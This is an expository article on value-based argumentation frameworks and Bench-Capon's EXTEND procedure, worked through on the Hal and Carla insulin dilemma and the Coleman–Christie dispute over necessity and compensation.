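# Formal argumentation applied to moral dilemmas: practical reasoning schemes and the insulin case

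## The insulin case and the dispute over compensation

Formal argumentation is a field shared by logic, philosophy and computer science. Researchers break a disagreement into separate arguments, record which ones conflict, and use explicit rules to work out which ones a person can consistently accept. Most of this work has concerned what someone should believe given incomplete or conflicting evidence. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, apply it to choices about what to do, particularly moral ones. They treat such a choice as a set of arguments for and against the available actions. Each argument rests on a value, a good such as life or freedom that the action would promote or demote, and a ranking of the values determines which arguments to accept when they conflict.

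Their main moral example, which comes from a dispute in legal philosophy, concerns two diabetics, Hal and Carla, and a supply of insulin. Jules Coleman invented the pair for his book *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), simplifying an earlier story by the philosopher Joel Feinberg. George Christie, a law professor at Duke University, rejected Coleman's conclusions. The dispute is worth setting out before the formal method, because any verdict the method gives on Hal will concern a question on which careful people who know all the facts disagree.

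### Two versions of the case

Hal loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. If he does not get more at once, he will lapse into a coma and die. He knows that Carla, who is also diabetic, keeps insulin in her house. Carla is out, Hal has no permission to enter, and he has no time to buy more elsewhere. He enters the house, takes insulin and uses it.

The published versions differ over what Carla stands to lose. In Coleman's version, which Christie (2006) retells in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, Hal first makes sure he leaves Carla enough insulin for her own daily dose. Atkinson and Bench-Capon omit that precaution in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*. In their version, Hal may be putting Carla's life in danger because she will later need the insulin, and how much danger she is in depends on who has money.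 If Hal has money, he can replace what he took before Carla needs it. If only Carla has money, she can buy more, because her need is not immediate. If neither has money, her life is in real danger.

In Coleman's story, Hal takes Carla's property to save his life, and paying her afterwards compensates her for the loss. In the Liverpool story, taking her insulin may also endanger her life, and the payment can be what keeps her alive. Someone who thinks that nobody should have to pay for property used up in saving a life could still consistently insist that the Liverpool Hal pay.

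The case raises two questions: whether Hal was justified in taking the insulin, and whether he must compensate Carla by replacing it or paying her for it. Philosophers and lawyers call an act justified if it was not wrong in the circumstances, and excused if it was wrong but the person who did it does not deserve the usual blame. In law, necessity is the plea that breaking a rule was the only way to avoid something worse. Berger, writing on Canadian law, argues that necessity is a justification and not an excuse, because a person may sometimes rightly pursue a value worth more than obedience to the law. If Hal's life is such a value, he was justified in taking the insulin, but this does not settle whether he must compensate Carla.

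### Coleman: justified, and in debt

Coleman holds that Hal was justified and that he must pay. He relies on a distinction that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson drew in a lecture of 1976, between infringing a right and violating it. Suppose that Carla has a right that something be so, here that her insulin stay where she left it. Hal infringes the right if he makes it not so. He violates the right only if he also acts wrongly or unjustly in doing that. On Christie's account of it, the argument comes to this:

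1. Carla has a right that nobody take her insulin without her permission.
2. Hal takes it, so he infringes her right.
3. He needs the insulin to survive and he leaves Carla her dose, so he does not act wrongly in taking it.
4. He therefore infringes her right without violating it, and the taking is justified.
5. A person who infringes a right, even blamelessly, has done something that the other person had a right he not do, and for that he owes compensation.
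6. Hal therefore owes Carla compensation, and if he never pays he does violate her right.

The argument depends most on step 5, and the best support for that step is a story Feinberg told in 1978. A backpacker stranded in remote country by an unexpected blizzard breaks a window to get into an unoccupied cabin. He shelters there for three days, eats the stored food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Hardly anyone would tell him to freeze outside. Feinberg thought that almost everyone would also say that he owes the owner for the window, the food and the furniture. If both reactions are sound, a person can do nothing wrong and still owe compensation, and the owner's right explains the debt, because the emergency entitled the backpacker to use the cabin but did not make it his.

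Coleman goes further and describes the taking as an "ex post contract", a bargain that the parties in effect make after the event. On this view, the taking is justified only if Hal pays compensation, or is at least prepared to pay it, whereas in the six steps above his justification is complete before compensation is considered. This difference determines how damaging an argument from poverty can be.

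### Hal without money

Atkinson and Bench-Capon attribute such an argument to Christie. If Hal had no money and could not compensate Carla, his immediate need would still justify taking the insulin, since no one should die because of poverty. In their account, Christie concludes from this that Hal cannot be *obliged* to compensate Carla even when he is able to.

The first half of the argument is persuasive. If payment were a strict condition of justification, a rich diabetic could take the insulin to save his life, while a poor one would have to let himself die. The case of a penniless Hal therefore refutes the contract picture, at least in the version that requires Hal to actually pay. It is a weaker objection to a version that requires only that he be willing to pay if he ever can, because a poor man can meet that condition.

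But the example establishes only that Hal's justification does not depend on payment, and it does not follow that he has no duty to pay. That conclusion also needs the premise that a duty to pay could exist only as a condition of the justification, which Coleman's fifth step denies. In that step, the duty comes from the infringement, and Hal infringes Carla's right in the same way whether he is rich or poor. Poverty affects whether anyone can reasonably demand the money now. A borrower who has lost everything cannot repay a loan, but nobody infers that borrowers with savings owe nothing. The majority in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, the 1910 Minnesota decision on which much of this literature relies, similarly wrote that a starving man may take what he needs to stay alive without moral guilt, but that one could hardly say he had no obligation to pay for it once he became able.

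The argument may be motivated by fairness, since it seems wrong that only one of two people who did the same thing for the same reason should have to pay. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't excuse the Hal who can pay. The poor Hal owes compensation too, although nobody can collect it for now. Ordinary debts also go uncollected when people can't pay, and nobody thinks this makes the debts of those who can pay void.

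Christie uses the penniless Hal differently in his 2006 article, much of which derives from his "The Defense of Necessity Considered from the Legal and Moral Points of View" (*Duke Law Journal* 48, no. 5, 1999). He asks what happens to the duty to pay if Hal is penniless, or if Carla is a billionaire, and answers that morality allows for more than paying full market price or nothing. When someone destroys another's property to save a life, the moral debt might exceed the replacement cost, or it might be only an expression of gratitude or a readiness to be as forbearing when somebody else is in need. A rich Hal who took something valuable might well owe Carla money or, better still, help if she has fallen on hard times. This claim is weaker than the one in the Liverpool summary and much easier to defend, but it is harder to represent in a model in which Hal either compensates Carla or does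 not.

### What the courts decided

*Vincent* at first resembles Coleman's case. The steamship Reynolds was unloading at the plaintiff's dock when a storm came up, and by the time it finished, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour and no tug would come. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing each rope that parted or chafed, sometimes with a larger one, while the waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 in damage to it. The Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that the master was justified in staying, but made the shipowners pay because those in charge of the ship had deliberately preserved it at the dock's expense. Two judges dissented. They understood the majority's reasoning to mean that the shipowners would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held, and they did not see why replacing ropes, in a storm whose violence the master could not reasonably have foreseen,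 should create a liability.

Coleman reads the decision as holding that the act was right but compensation was still owed. Christie replies that the decision has little bearing on Hal's case. No life was at stake, and one witness expected that, at worst, the ship would have run aground on mudflats if she had tried to leave. Christie also argues that the result can be explained without a special privilege. The crew knowingly damaged one person's property to save another's, and he finds it neither surprising nor controversial that compensation should follow.

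Christie finds that the few decisions in cases where lives were in danger went against compensation. In *Mouse's Case* (1609), a passenger on a Thames ferry threw another passenger's goods overboard to keep the barge from sinking. The court held that he had acted lawfully and owed nothing, and that if a tempest caused the danger and the ferryman was not at fault, everyone had to bear his own loss. In 1956 the House of Lords refused compensation to a landowner whose property a tanker had fouled with oil. The master had discharged the oil to save the ship and her crew, and the trial judge had found no negligence. The American Law Institute, by contrast, took Coleman's side on payment in its two Restatements of Torts, summaries of American law published in 1934 and 1965, but conceded in the notes to the second that there was scarcely any authority for the rule on taking and using other people's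 goods. Christie found one later judgment that clearly echoes the Restatements. In that 1974 case, a driver had swerved onto private land and done $270 worth of damage, and the Texas court cited only the Restatement as authority.

He also argues from consequences. A pilot making a forced landing should not be weighing the price of a flower bed against the risk of landing on rocks, and a rescuer who is in no danger himself may hesitate to help if he expects a bill. This argument is stronger for rescuers than for Hal, who would take the insulin whatever he had to pay afterwards. And if the courts excuse Hal, Carla bears the loss.

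A larger difficulty with citing these precedents on Hal's behalf is that they concern property that someone destroyed, while Hal consumed Carla's. Christie is much stricter about consumption, and he doubts that Hal was justified in the first place. He writes that the taking would almost certainly have counted as theft in 1910, and he could find no prosecution for theft in which the defendant had even raised necessity. If Carla came home and refused to let Hal have any insulin, Christie believes that she could defend it by force, though not by deadly force unless she reasonably thought that he might take all of it. The drafters of the second Restatement took the opposite view, and one of their illustrations is a patient who takes medicine from a pharmacist unwilling to sell it. Christie has similar moral doubts. Cities contain many people who are hungry or homeless through no fault of their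 own, and he does not think that society could tolerate their helping themselves to other people's goods. He acknowledges an older tradition against him, in which Thomas Aquinas and John Locke both gave the needy some claim on what others have to spare.

Yet Christie grants that if Hal did take the insulin, he would have a legal obligation to compensate Carla. So on Coleman's own facts, the two men agree that Hal must legally pay. But Coleman sees the payment as the price of a permitted act, while Christie sees it as a remedy for an act that the law does not permit. Christie remarks that someone who looks only at the sums may find it hard to tell a fine from a tax. Their agreement matters for anyone who wants to use the case as a test, because the Liverpool summary attributes the opposite position to Christie on both questions, saying that Hal is justified and need not pay.

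### Whether the debt disproves the right

If compensation is a remedy for a wrong, Thomson's distinction begins to look unnecessary. The main philosophical reply to Coleman is that a debt shows that the right to take did not cover the case. Suppose the emergency gave Hal a right to take the insulin, as he claims. Then Carla had no right against him at that moment, because her ownership did not extend to emergencies like his, much as a landowner's control of a field stops at a public footpath. Hal therefore has nothing to compensate. If he does owe her, he had no right to take her insulin, and he wronged her, however forgivably. Neither alternative leaves room for a right that Hal may permissibly override but must still pay for overriding.

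The cabin case is a problem for this reply, because anyone who accepts it must hold either that the backpacker wrongs the owner by saving himself from freezing or that he owes nothing for the furniture. A reader who finds both hard to believe has a reason to keep the distinction between infringing and violating a right. Another option comes from the law of restitution, under which a person unjustly enriched at someone else's expense must give back the gain, even if no right was infringed. Hal would owe Carla because he is better off at her expense. But this raises the original disagreement again, since it is disputed whether Hal's gain is *unjust* if he was entitled to take the insulin.

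In a chapter on necessity in *Choosing between Competing Visions of the Good*, Christie observes that philosophers who have considered the question all seem to believe that compensation is due whenever someone destroys property to save a life. Legal scholars are more divided. The philosophers' agreement is some evidence for Coleman's conclusion about payment, but it does not show whether infringement or restitution explains why compensation is due.

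### Reasoning about what to do

Coleman and Christie agree on the facts of what Hal did but disagree about whether he should have done it and what he should do next. Reasoning about what to do is called practical reasoning. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, explain that it differs from reasoning about beliefs because it involves choice. They hold that complete information leaves only one set of beliefs a rational person can adopt, while two rational people with the same complete information may still choose different goals and actions.

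Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to give practical reasoning the form of a short proof, the practical syllogism. A standard example concerns a train: I am to be in London at 4.15; if I catch the 2.30, I will be in London at 4.15; so I will catch the 2.30. Hal could similarly reason that he needs insulin; if he takes Carla's, he will have insulin; so he will take Carla's. Atkinson and colleagues list three ways in which someone can accept both premises of such an argument and reject its conclusion. There may be another way to reach the goal, such as getting a spare dose from a neighbour. The action may rule out a different one with better results. Or it may have side effects bad enough to make the goal not worth pursuing, which in this case means leaving Carla short of insulin. The philosopher John Searle considered a revised version in which the reasoner seeks the best means, all things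 considered, to what he wants, all things considered, but he was not satisfied with it. Nobody can consider all things, and working out what counts as best is a large part of what practical reasoning is for.

The Liverpool authors therefore give up the idea of proof. Following Douglas Walton, a theorist of argumentation, they treat an argument for an action as a presumptive reason, one that stands until someone successfully challenges it. Hal's need for insulin gives him such a reason to enter the house. The danger to Carla is a challenge to it, which Hal's ability to replace the insulin in time may answer. Nobody can list every objection in advance, so the discussion can always reopen. A presumptive reason is weaker than a proof but stronger than a suggestion, because anyone who wants to set it aside has to say what is wrong with it.

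What the reasons support depends on the sense of "should", and Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish three. Prudentially, Hal should do whatever serves his own interests, so he should clearly take the insulin. Morally, he has to consider the interests of everyone the action affects, including Carla. Legally, he should do what his legal system requires. Coleman and Feinberg claim that Hal and the backpacker were justified both legally and morally, whereas Christie treats these as separate questions and allows that a person may have a moral obligation without a legal one.

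The two authors follow R. M. Hare, a leading British moral philosopher of the twentieth century, in starting moral reasoning from the particular case. In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare described two kinds of people who go wrong: those so rigid that they know what they ought to do as soon as they notice the most general features of a situation, and those who won't decide, even in a familiar situation, until they have examined every detail. Wiser people, in Hare's view, think hard about the crucial cases and then store the answer in a form general enough to reuse without so much thought. On this account, serious moral reasoning produces principles, which can then guide everyday decisions. In Hal's case, one works through what Hal could do and what each person would lose under each option, and may arrive at a principle at the end, rather than starting from "never steal" or "life comes before property"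 and reading off the answer.

The Liverpool method still requires a list of values and a ranking of them as input. Atkinson and colleagues themselves agree with Searle that an order of preference is more often a product of practical reasoning than an input to it. A critic could fairly call the ranking "life above property" a moral principle. The difference is one of degree, since a person given the ranking knows which consideration to prefer when two conflict but must still work out which considerations the case contains and whether they conflict.

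The ranking belongs to an audience, a notion from Chaim Perelman, a philosopher of law and argument. Bench-Capon (2001), in *Book Review*, explains it while discussing Christie's *The Notion of an Ideal Audience in Legal Argument* (2000). For Perelman, whether an argument is accepted depends on its audience as well as its content. For example, Bench-Capon can persuade some students to learn predicate calculus, a basic system of logic, by announcing an examination question on it, but he needs a very different argument to persuade his colleagues that the topic belongs in the syllabus. Perelman saw that a speaker could also persuade an audience by appealing to its prejudices, so he added the universal audience, made up of those who the speaker thinks ought to agree. Every culture constructs its own universal audience. Christie prefers the term "ideal audience", and Bench-Capon approves of the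 change because polling people cannot establish what such an audience accepts.

Bench-Capon takes from the book the idea that an ideal audience has a set of values and an order of preference among them. One of his examples is the dispute over compensation. According to Christie, those who accept the Restatements presuppose an audience that values life more than property, but not so much more that it would excuse innocent people from paying for property they unavoidably destroy in saving lives. On this view, Coleman and Christie are addressing different audiences, and neither need have made a logical mistake.

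The example also reveals a difficulty for any method that relies only on ranking values. An audience that would excuse a rescuer from payment and one that would make him pay both rank life above property. They disagree about whether life outranks property by enough to excuse him, and a ranking shows only the order of the values. To represent the disagreement, a modeller has to treat taking the insulin and paying for it as separate actions, each with its own arguments, and may also have to distinguish Hal's life from Carla's and ask what the payment protects besides property.

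To apply the method, the user first describes the situation as a set of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and the values that each change promotes or demotes. The user then applies an argument scheme, a fixed pattern of premises and conclusion, to generate presumptive reasons for and against the actions, and uses a list of critical questions to generate attacks on those reasons. Next, the user arranges the arguments and attacks in a graph of the kind Bench-Capon introduced in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*. Finally, an audience's ranking of values determines which attacks succeed, and the arguments that remain give that audience's verdict on Hal.

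## Deciding between arguments by ranking values

Bench-Capon applied the last step of this procedure, evaluating the arguments, to Hal's case in 2002, before he and Atkinson had a systematic way of producing the arguments. He wrote down six arguments about the insulin, recorded which ones attack which, and worked out what a person would have to accept under each ranking of life and property. Under both rankings, Hal must replace the insulin he takes. How much weight to give that agreement depends on how the calculation works and what goes into it.

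### Arguments and attacks

The calculation extends a theory from computer science. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), Phan Minh Dung ignored the content of arguments and represented only the conflicts between them. His argumentation framework is a pair AF = ⟨AR, attacks⟩, where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs of those arguments. A pair (A, B) in attacks means that A attacks B. The framework can be drawn as a graph with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack.

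In Dung's opening example, two people whose countries are at war quarrel about who is blocking negotiations. The first says that his government cannot negotiate with a government that refuses to recognise it. The second answers that the refusal is mutual. These two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then adds that the other government is terrorist, which would justify not recognising it. This remark attacks the second speaker's answer.

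Four definitions determine which arguments a person can hold together:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in the set attacks any argument in the set.
- An argument A is *acceptable* with respect to a set S if, for every argument that attacks A, some member of S attacks that attacker. S then defends A.
- A set S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and every argument in it is acceptable with respect to S.
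- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.

Before the remark about terrorism, the quarrel has two preferred extensions, each containing one speaker's argument, and nothing in the framework favours either. After the remark, the only preferred extension contains both of the first speaker's arguments. Dung sums up the principle with an old saying, that the one who has the last word laughs best. Every framework has at least one preferred extension, but it may be empty. If A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, no argument can be accepted, because accepting A means rejecting B, and then nothing prevents C from defeating A.

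### When an attack succeeds

In such a framework, an attack on an argument succeeds unless another argument defeats the attacker. Bench-Capon objected that moral and legal disputes often don't work this way. One person wants to raise income tax because that promotes equality, and another opposes it because enterprise should be rewarded. Each can admit that the other has a point without changing their mind, because they rank equality and enterprise differently.

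He therefore added values. A value-based argumentation framework, or VAF, has five parts: ⟨AR, attacks, V, val, valpref⟩. V is a non-empty set of values, and val assigns to each argument the one value that accepting it would promote or defend. The last part, valpref, is a ranking, so that valpref(v, w) means that the audience prefers v to w. The ranking has to be consistent. If v ranks above w and w above x, then v ranks above x, and no value ranks above itself. The new rule is the definition of defeat:

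A defeats B if and only if attacks(A, B) and not valpref(val(B), val(A)).

An attack fails only if the audience strictly prefers the value of the attacked argument to that of the attacking one. If the two arguments share a value, or the audience has no preference between their values, the attack succeeds. An argument based on the value of life can therefore defeat another such argument for every audience, and much of the result about Hal depends on this.

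Dung's other definitions carry over with "defeats" in place of "attacks", so a conflict-free set may now contain an attack, as long as the attack fails. Someone who prefers life to property can therefore accept both that Hal was justified because he needed the insulin to survive and that he ought to pay for it, even if the demand for payment attacks his justification. Bench-Capon takes this to be Coleman's view.

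In the 2002 version, the ranking is part of the framework. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) replaces that single ranking with a set of audiences, one for each ranking under consideration, so that people who rank values differently can use the same graph. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* (2021) suggests deleting the attacks that fail for a given audience, then treating what is left as an ordinary Dung framework.

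### The algorithm

Bench-Capon calls his procedure for finding an audience's preferred extension EXTEND. It has six lines.

1. S := {s ∈ AR : no y ∈ AR defeats s}. Collect every argument that nothing defeats.
2. R := {r ∈ AR : some s ∈ S defeats r}. Collect every argument that a member of S defeats.
3. If S = ∅, return S and halt. If the first line found nothing, stop.
4. AR′ := AR \ (S ∪ R). Keep only the arguments still undecided.
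5. attacks′ := attacks \ ((S × R) ∪ (R × AR) ∪ (AR × R)). Delete every attack by or on a rejected argument.
6. Return S ∪ EXTEND(AR′, attacks′). Repeat the procedure on what remains, and add the result to S.

When the audience rejects an argument, line 5 removes that argument's attacks. Any of its targets that have no other attackers then enter S on the next pass. The procedure must end because each pass that leads to another settles at least one argument. It is correct because an argument enters S only if nothing defeats it, or if accepted arguments have already defeated everything that does.

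EXTEND requires a graph in which the successful attacks form no cycle, meaning that no chain of them leads back to the argument where it started. Values usually guarantee this. If a cycle contains arguments with different values, and the audience has ranked those values, then somewhere in the cycle an argument with a lower value attacks one with a higher value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. Each audience with a complete ranking therefore gets exactly one preferred extension, which is not empty, provided that no cycle has the same value throughout. Bench-Capon regards single-valued cycles as a sign of trouble in the reasoning. A cycle with an odd number of arguments resembles a paradox, and one with an even number leaves no rational basis for choosing between two alternatives.

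### Six arguments about the insulin

The analysis of Hal uses two values, life and property, and six arguments:

- (a) Necessity: a person may use other people's property to save his own life. Value: life.
- (b) Payment: a person who infringes another's property rights should compensate the owner. Value: property.
- (c) Poverty: Hal should be able to take the insulin even if he cannot pay, because no one should die of poverty. Value: life.
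- (d) Theft: starvation is not a recognised defence to theft, even of food. Value: property.
- (e) Danger: by using Carla's insulin, Hal endangers her life. Value: life.
- (f) Equal risk: no one should save his own life by endangering another's. Value: life.

Bench-Capon also uses (a) in the broader form that a person may do anything to preserve his own life, and in this form it attacks (f). He reads (b) as the claim that Hal is justified if and only if he compensates Carla, so (b) can both restrict Hal's right and address the worry about Carla's safety.

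There are eight attacks. The last two columns apply the defeat rule to each of them.

| Attack | Why the arguments conflict | Life ranked first | Property ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b) on (a) | If Hal must pay, his right to take is not unconditional | fails | succeeds |
| (e) on (a) | Hal's need does not entitle him to risk Carla's life | succeeds | succeeds |
| (b) on (e) | Replacing the insulin removes the danger to Carla | fails | succeeds |
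| (c) on (b) | A condition of payment would let a poor man die | succeeds | fails |
| (d) on (c) | The law does not excuse poor people who steal to live | fails | succeeds |
| (f) on (c) | Poverty does not entitle Hal to shift the danger to Carla | succeeds | succeeds |
| (a) on (d) | A right to take what one needs to live covers the starving too | succeeds | fails |
| (a) on (f) | A right to do anything to survive includes endangering others | succeeds | succeeds |

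The first audience ranks life above property. At the start, only (e), the danger to Carla, is undefeated, because its sole attacker, (b), has the lower value. So (e) enters S and defeats (a), the necessity argument. Nothing then attacks (d) or (f), so both enter on the second pass. Argument (f) defeats the poverty argument (c), which was the only attacker of the payment argument (b), so (b) enters on the third pass. No arguments are left to add on the fourth pass, and the procedure halts with {b, d, e, f}.

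An audience that ranks property above life reaches a result sooner. Nothing defeats (b) or (d) on the first pass, because their attackers promote the lower-ranked value. The payment argument defeats the necessity and danger arguments, and the theft argument defeats the poverty argument. Only (f) remains, and it is accepted on the second pass because (a) has been eliminated, so the result is {b, d, f}.

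Both audiences accept (b), (d) and (f). Bench-Capon calls these arguments *objectively acceptable* because they belong to the preferred extension under every ranking of the values. The danger argument (e) is *subjectively acceptable* because only the audience that ranks life first accepts it. The necessity and poverty arguments are *indefensible* because no audience accepts them. Bench-Capon concludes that Hal can take the insulin only if he replaces it before Carla needs it, and so only if he is able to replace it.

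This is a harsh conclusion for a penniless Hal, though in this version Carla may die if he takes her insulin. Bench-Capon thinks it fair that the rightful owner has first claim on the insulin, ahead of anyone who can get hold of it. But this uses ownership to choose between two lives, and someone who ranks life first might want a different tie-breaker. She might also point out that Hal is certain to die without the insulin, while Carla only might. The label "life" on (e) is the same whether Carla faces a remote risk or certain death.

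The word "only" in the conclusion also needs care, because Hal's permission to take the insulin if he pays depends on reading (b) as "if and only if". Both audiences reject (a), the unconditional right to take, and no other argument in the graph supports that permission. If (b) means simply that people should pay for what they take, the accepted set contains a duty but no permission.

### Why both rankings lead to payment

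The two rankings lead to the same conclusion for different reasons. Someone who ranks property first concludes that Hal must pay, because his plea of poverty carries too little weight to defeat the argument for payment. Someone who ranks life first must count Carla's life as well as Hal's, so she cannot let him do whatever it takes to survive. She then has no answer to the principle that he should not save himself at another's expense, so his poverty does not excuse leaving Carla without insulin.

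Bench-Capon traces the result to a general feature of odd cycles with two values. Five of the attacks form a cycle in which (b) attacks (e), (e) attacks (a), (a) attacks (f), (f) attacks (c), and (c) attacks (b). Four consecutive arguments in the cycle rest on life and the other rests on property. He calls a run of consecutive arguments with the same value a *chain*. Attacks inside a chain always succeed, so if an audience accepts the first argument of a chain, it rejects the second, accepts the third, and so on.

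Now consider an argument that comes straight after a chain of even length. Here it is (b), after the life chain (e), (a), (f), (c). There are two possibilities:

- If property ranks higher, the attack from (c) fails, and (b) stands.
- If life ranks higher, the attack from (b) on (e) fails. The audience accepts (e), rejects (a), accepts (f) and rejects (c). The only attacker of (b) is gone, and (b) stands again.

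The same reasoning covers any chain of even length, and every odd cycle with exactly two values contains one. The chains alternate between the two values around the cycle, so the number of chains is even. If every chain had an odd length, the total number of arguments would be even, so in an odd cycle at least one chain must have an even length. The argument after that chain is acceptable on both rankings. The smallest case is a cycle of three arguments in which two share one value and the third has the other. The third argument is always acceptable.

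Cycles of even length have no such guarantee. Without (e) and (f), the remaining four arguments form a cycle in which life and property alternate. An audience that ranks life first accepts the necessity and poverty arguments, and one that ranks property first accepts the payment and theft arguments, so the two audiences accept no argument in common.

The cycle is only a guide when it is part of a larger graph, because an outside argument can attack one of its members and change the result. The six-argument graph has three attacks outside the five-cycle, so the calculation had to cover the whole graph. With two values, this means running EXTEND twice, once for each ranking. With more values, the number of rankings grows quickly, and so does the computation needed to prove that an argument is acceptable on all of them.

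### Carla as a pharmacist

Bench-Capon next changes the facts so that Carla is a pharmacist and not a diabetic. Hal's taking her insulin no longer threatens her life, so (e) is removed. For an audience that ranks life first, nothing now defeats necessity. This audience accepts (a), which defeats (d) and (f). Poverty is then undefeated and defeats payment, so the audience accepts {a, c}, meaning that Hal may take the insulin and need not pay. An audience that ranks property first still accepts {b, d, f}. Removing (e) has therefore changed payment from objectively to subjectively acceptable.

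He is uneasy about where this leaves the audience that ranks life first. It appears to license theft by anyone who is starving, provided that the victim is not starving too. So he continues the dispute with three more arguments:

- (g) Some other diabetic may be relying on Carla's stock, so Hal endangers that person's life.
- (h) Carla has enough insulin to meet any foreseeable demand.
- (k) Hal cannot know that, because Carla may have let her stock run down.

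The argument about other patients, (g), rests on life and attacks (a), taking over the role of (e). Payment attacks (g) as it attacked (e). The claim about Carla's stock, (h), attacks (g), and the claim about Hal's ignorance, (k), attacks (h). Bench-Capon wants factual arguments to defeat any argument regardless of its value, which he achieves in this graph by labelling (h) and (k) "life". He gives the results for the first, second and last rows of the table below. The other two come from running EXTEND after each single addition.

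| Arguments in the graph | Life ranked first | Property ranked first | Who accepts payment, (b)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) to (f), Carla diabetic | {b, d, e, f} | {b, d, f} | both |
| without (e), Carla a pharmacist | {a, c} | {b, d, f} | property first only |
| adding (g), other patients | {b, d, f, g} | {b, d, f} | both |
| adding (h), ample stock | {a, c, h} | {b, d, f, h} | property first only |
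| adding (k), Hal cannot know | {b, d, f, g, k} | {b, d, f, k} | both |

Bench-Capon stops at the last row and suggests that it represents the reasonable position. It may, but the outcome depends on where he stops. If someone answered (k) by saying that Hal had counted the packs on the shelf, the audience that ranks life first would again excuse him from paying.

It is also unclear whether (k) is a factual argument. Carla may have ample insulin even though Hal cannot know it. Whether his ignorance cancels that reassurance depends on the moral question of whether an act is justified by the actual circumstances or by what the person could know at the time. In the 2003 article, Bench-Capon makes fact a special value that every audience ranks above all others, since preferring a value to a fact would be wishful thinking. If it is uncertain whether Carla has ample insulin, the claim that she does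 and the claim that she does not attack each other. An audience then has two preferred extensions even if it has ranked all its values, and a determined opponent may choose whichever version of the facts suits him. This leaves the uncertainty open, whereas in the 2002 graph (k) resolves it against Hal.

### What "objective" does not mean

An argument is objectively acceptable if people must accept it however they rank the listed values, given the listed arguments and attacks. The term does not imply that the argument is true or that an impartial person would agree with it. Bench-Capon explicitly assumes that the parties already agree on which arguments to consider and which arguments attack which others.

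Bench-Capon's own later work shows how much depends on this assumption. In *Agreeing to Differ* (2002) and the 2003 article, he models the same case with a slightly different list of arguments. He divides the argument for payment into an objection, that it is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights, and a reply, that if Hal compensates her he has not infringed them. He keeps the arguments from necessity, poverty, theft and danger, but leaves out the principle that no one should save himself by endangering another. An audience that ranks life first now rejects the compensation argument, because the poverty argument defeats it, and only an audience that ranks property first accepts it. The one argument that both audiences accept is that poverty does not excuse theft, which Bench-Capon notes is also the one enshrined in law.

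If the modeller restores the missing principle, which attacks the poverty argument and is attacked by necessity as before, EXTEND again returns compensation under both rankings. In this second model, whether Hal's duty to compensate is "objective" therefore depends on whether the modeller includes one plausible moral principle.

The outcome depends as much on which arguments attack which as on how the values are ranked. In Coleman's version of the story Hal leaves Carla her daily dose, so the argument from danger has no basis. Deleting (e) from the six-argument graph gives the same sets as the pharmacist case, and an audience that ranks life first concludes that Hal need not pay. Coleman also put Hal's life before Carla's property, but concluded that Hal must pay. The difference comes from the attack of (c), poverty, on (b), payment. Poverty is an objection to payment as a condition of taking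 the insulin, but not to payment as a debt. If (b) asserts only the debt, the attack should be removed, and the audience that ranks life first then accepts {a, b, c}, which means that Hal was justified, that his poverty would not have changed that, and that he owes Carla for the insulin.

The calculation is still useful. If an argument is acceptable on every ranking, two people who disagree about whether life matters more than property learn that this disagreement does not affect whether to accept the argument. If they still disagree about the argument, one of them must reject an argument on the list, deny that some attack is a real conflict, or have another argument to add.

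### Where to add an argument

Bench-Capon expects people to do this, and the 2002 paper ends with advice for a disputant who dislikes the current result. The advice covers graphs with two values and a single new argument that attacks one existing argument. It depends on the disputed argument's position in its chain and on whether the chains attacking that chain have odd or even lengths.

A disputant can make an objectively acceptable argument indefensible only by attacking it, or an odd-numbered argument earlier in its chain, with an argument that has the same value as the one attacked. An attack from a different value fails for any audience that prefers the attacked argument's value, so at best it makes acceptance depend on the ranking. To overturn the duty to pay for everyone, Hal's advocate would need an objection to payment that rests on property. He might argue that owners as a group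 lose more than they gain from a rule of compensation, though he would have to make that convincing.

If he can't find such an objection, he can try to make payment subjective by attacking an odd-numbered argument in the chain that leads to it. In the five-cycle, these are (e), the danger to Carla, and (f), the principle of equal risk. Evidence that Carla has plenty of insulin would defeat (e). He could attack (f) by arguing that a person facing certain death now need not defer to someone who faces only a possible danger later. Either attack would lead the audience that ranks life first to reject payment. A further attack on (a) would not help, because both audiences have already rejected it.

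Carla's advocate can also waste effort by making the natural reply to the plea of poverty, which is (d), that the law does not excuse starving thieves. Because (d) appeals to the value of property, it fails with an audience that ranks life first. An audience that ranks property first doesn't need it, since for them the plea of poverty never defeated the argument for payment. Bench-Capon concludes more generally that once a line of argument has moved from one value to another, returning to the original value cannot change the status of the claim at its head. To persuade people who rank life first, Carla's advocate needs an argument about life, such as (f).

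This advice helps dishonest advocates as much as honest ones, because it tells a speaker where a new argument would change the outcome, and EXTEND does not check whether the arguments on the list are true. Someone who knows the graph can find the vulnerable point first and then look for something to say there. Arguments like (k) are especially convenient for this, since a speaker can nearly always claim that a person could not have been sure of a reassuring fact. In the pharmacist variant, each new reply about the stock reverses the verdict of the audience that ranks life first, so whoever speaks last before people run out of time or patience wins.

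A speaker can also influence how an audience ranks values. Bench-Capon describes a common tactic in which the speaker establishes what the audience prefers on an uncontroversial issue, then shows that the same preference commits it to something more debatable. In his second model, a person who insists on compensation has to rank property above life to protect that claim from the plea of poverty. He can then no longer use the danger to Carla's life against Hal, and must accept that Hal was entitled to take the insulin. This is fair if he really holds the ranking in both disputes, but it is a trick if he agreed to it while thinking about a small risk to life and a large loss of property, because the framework records only that he put property first. Listeners can best protect themselves by refusing to apply a ranking to a new case until they have seen what it commits them to there, and by asking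 for the full list of arguments and attacks before accepting that any conclusion holds for everyone.

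## Writing the case down as states, actions and values

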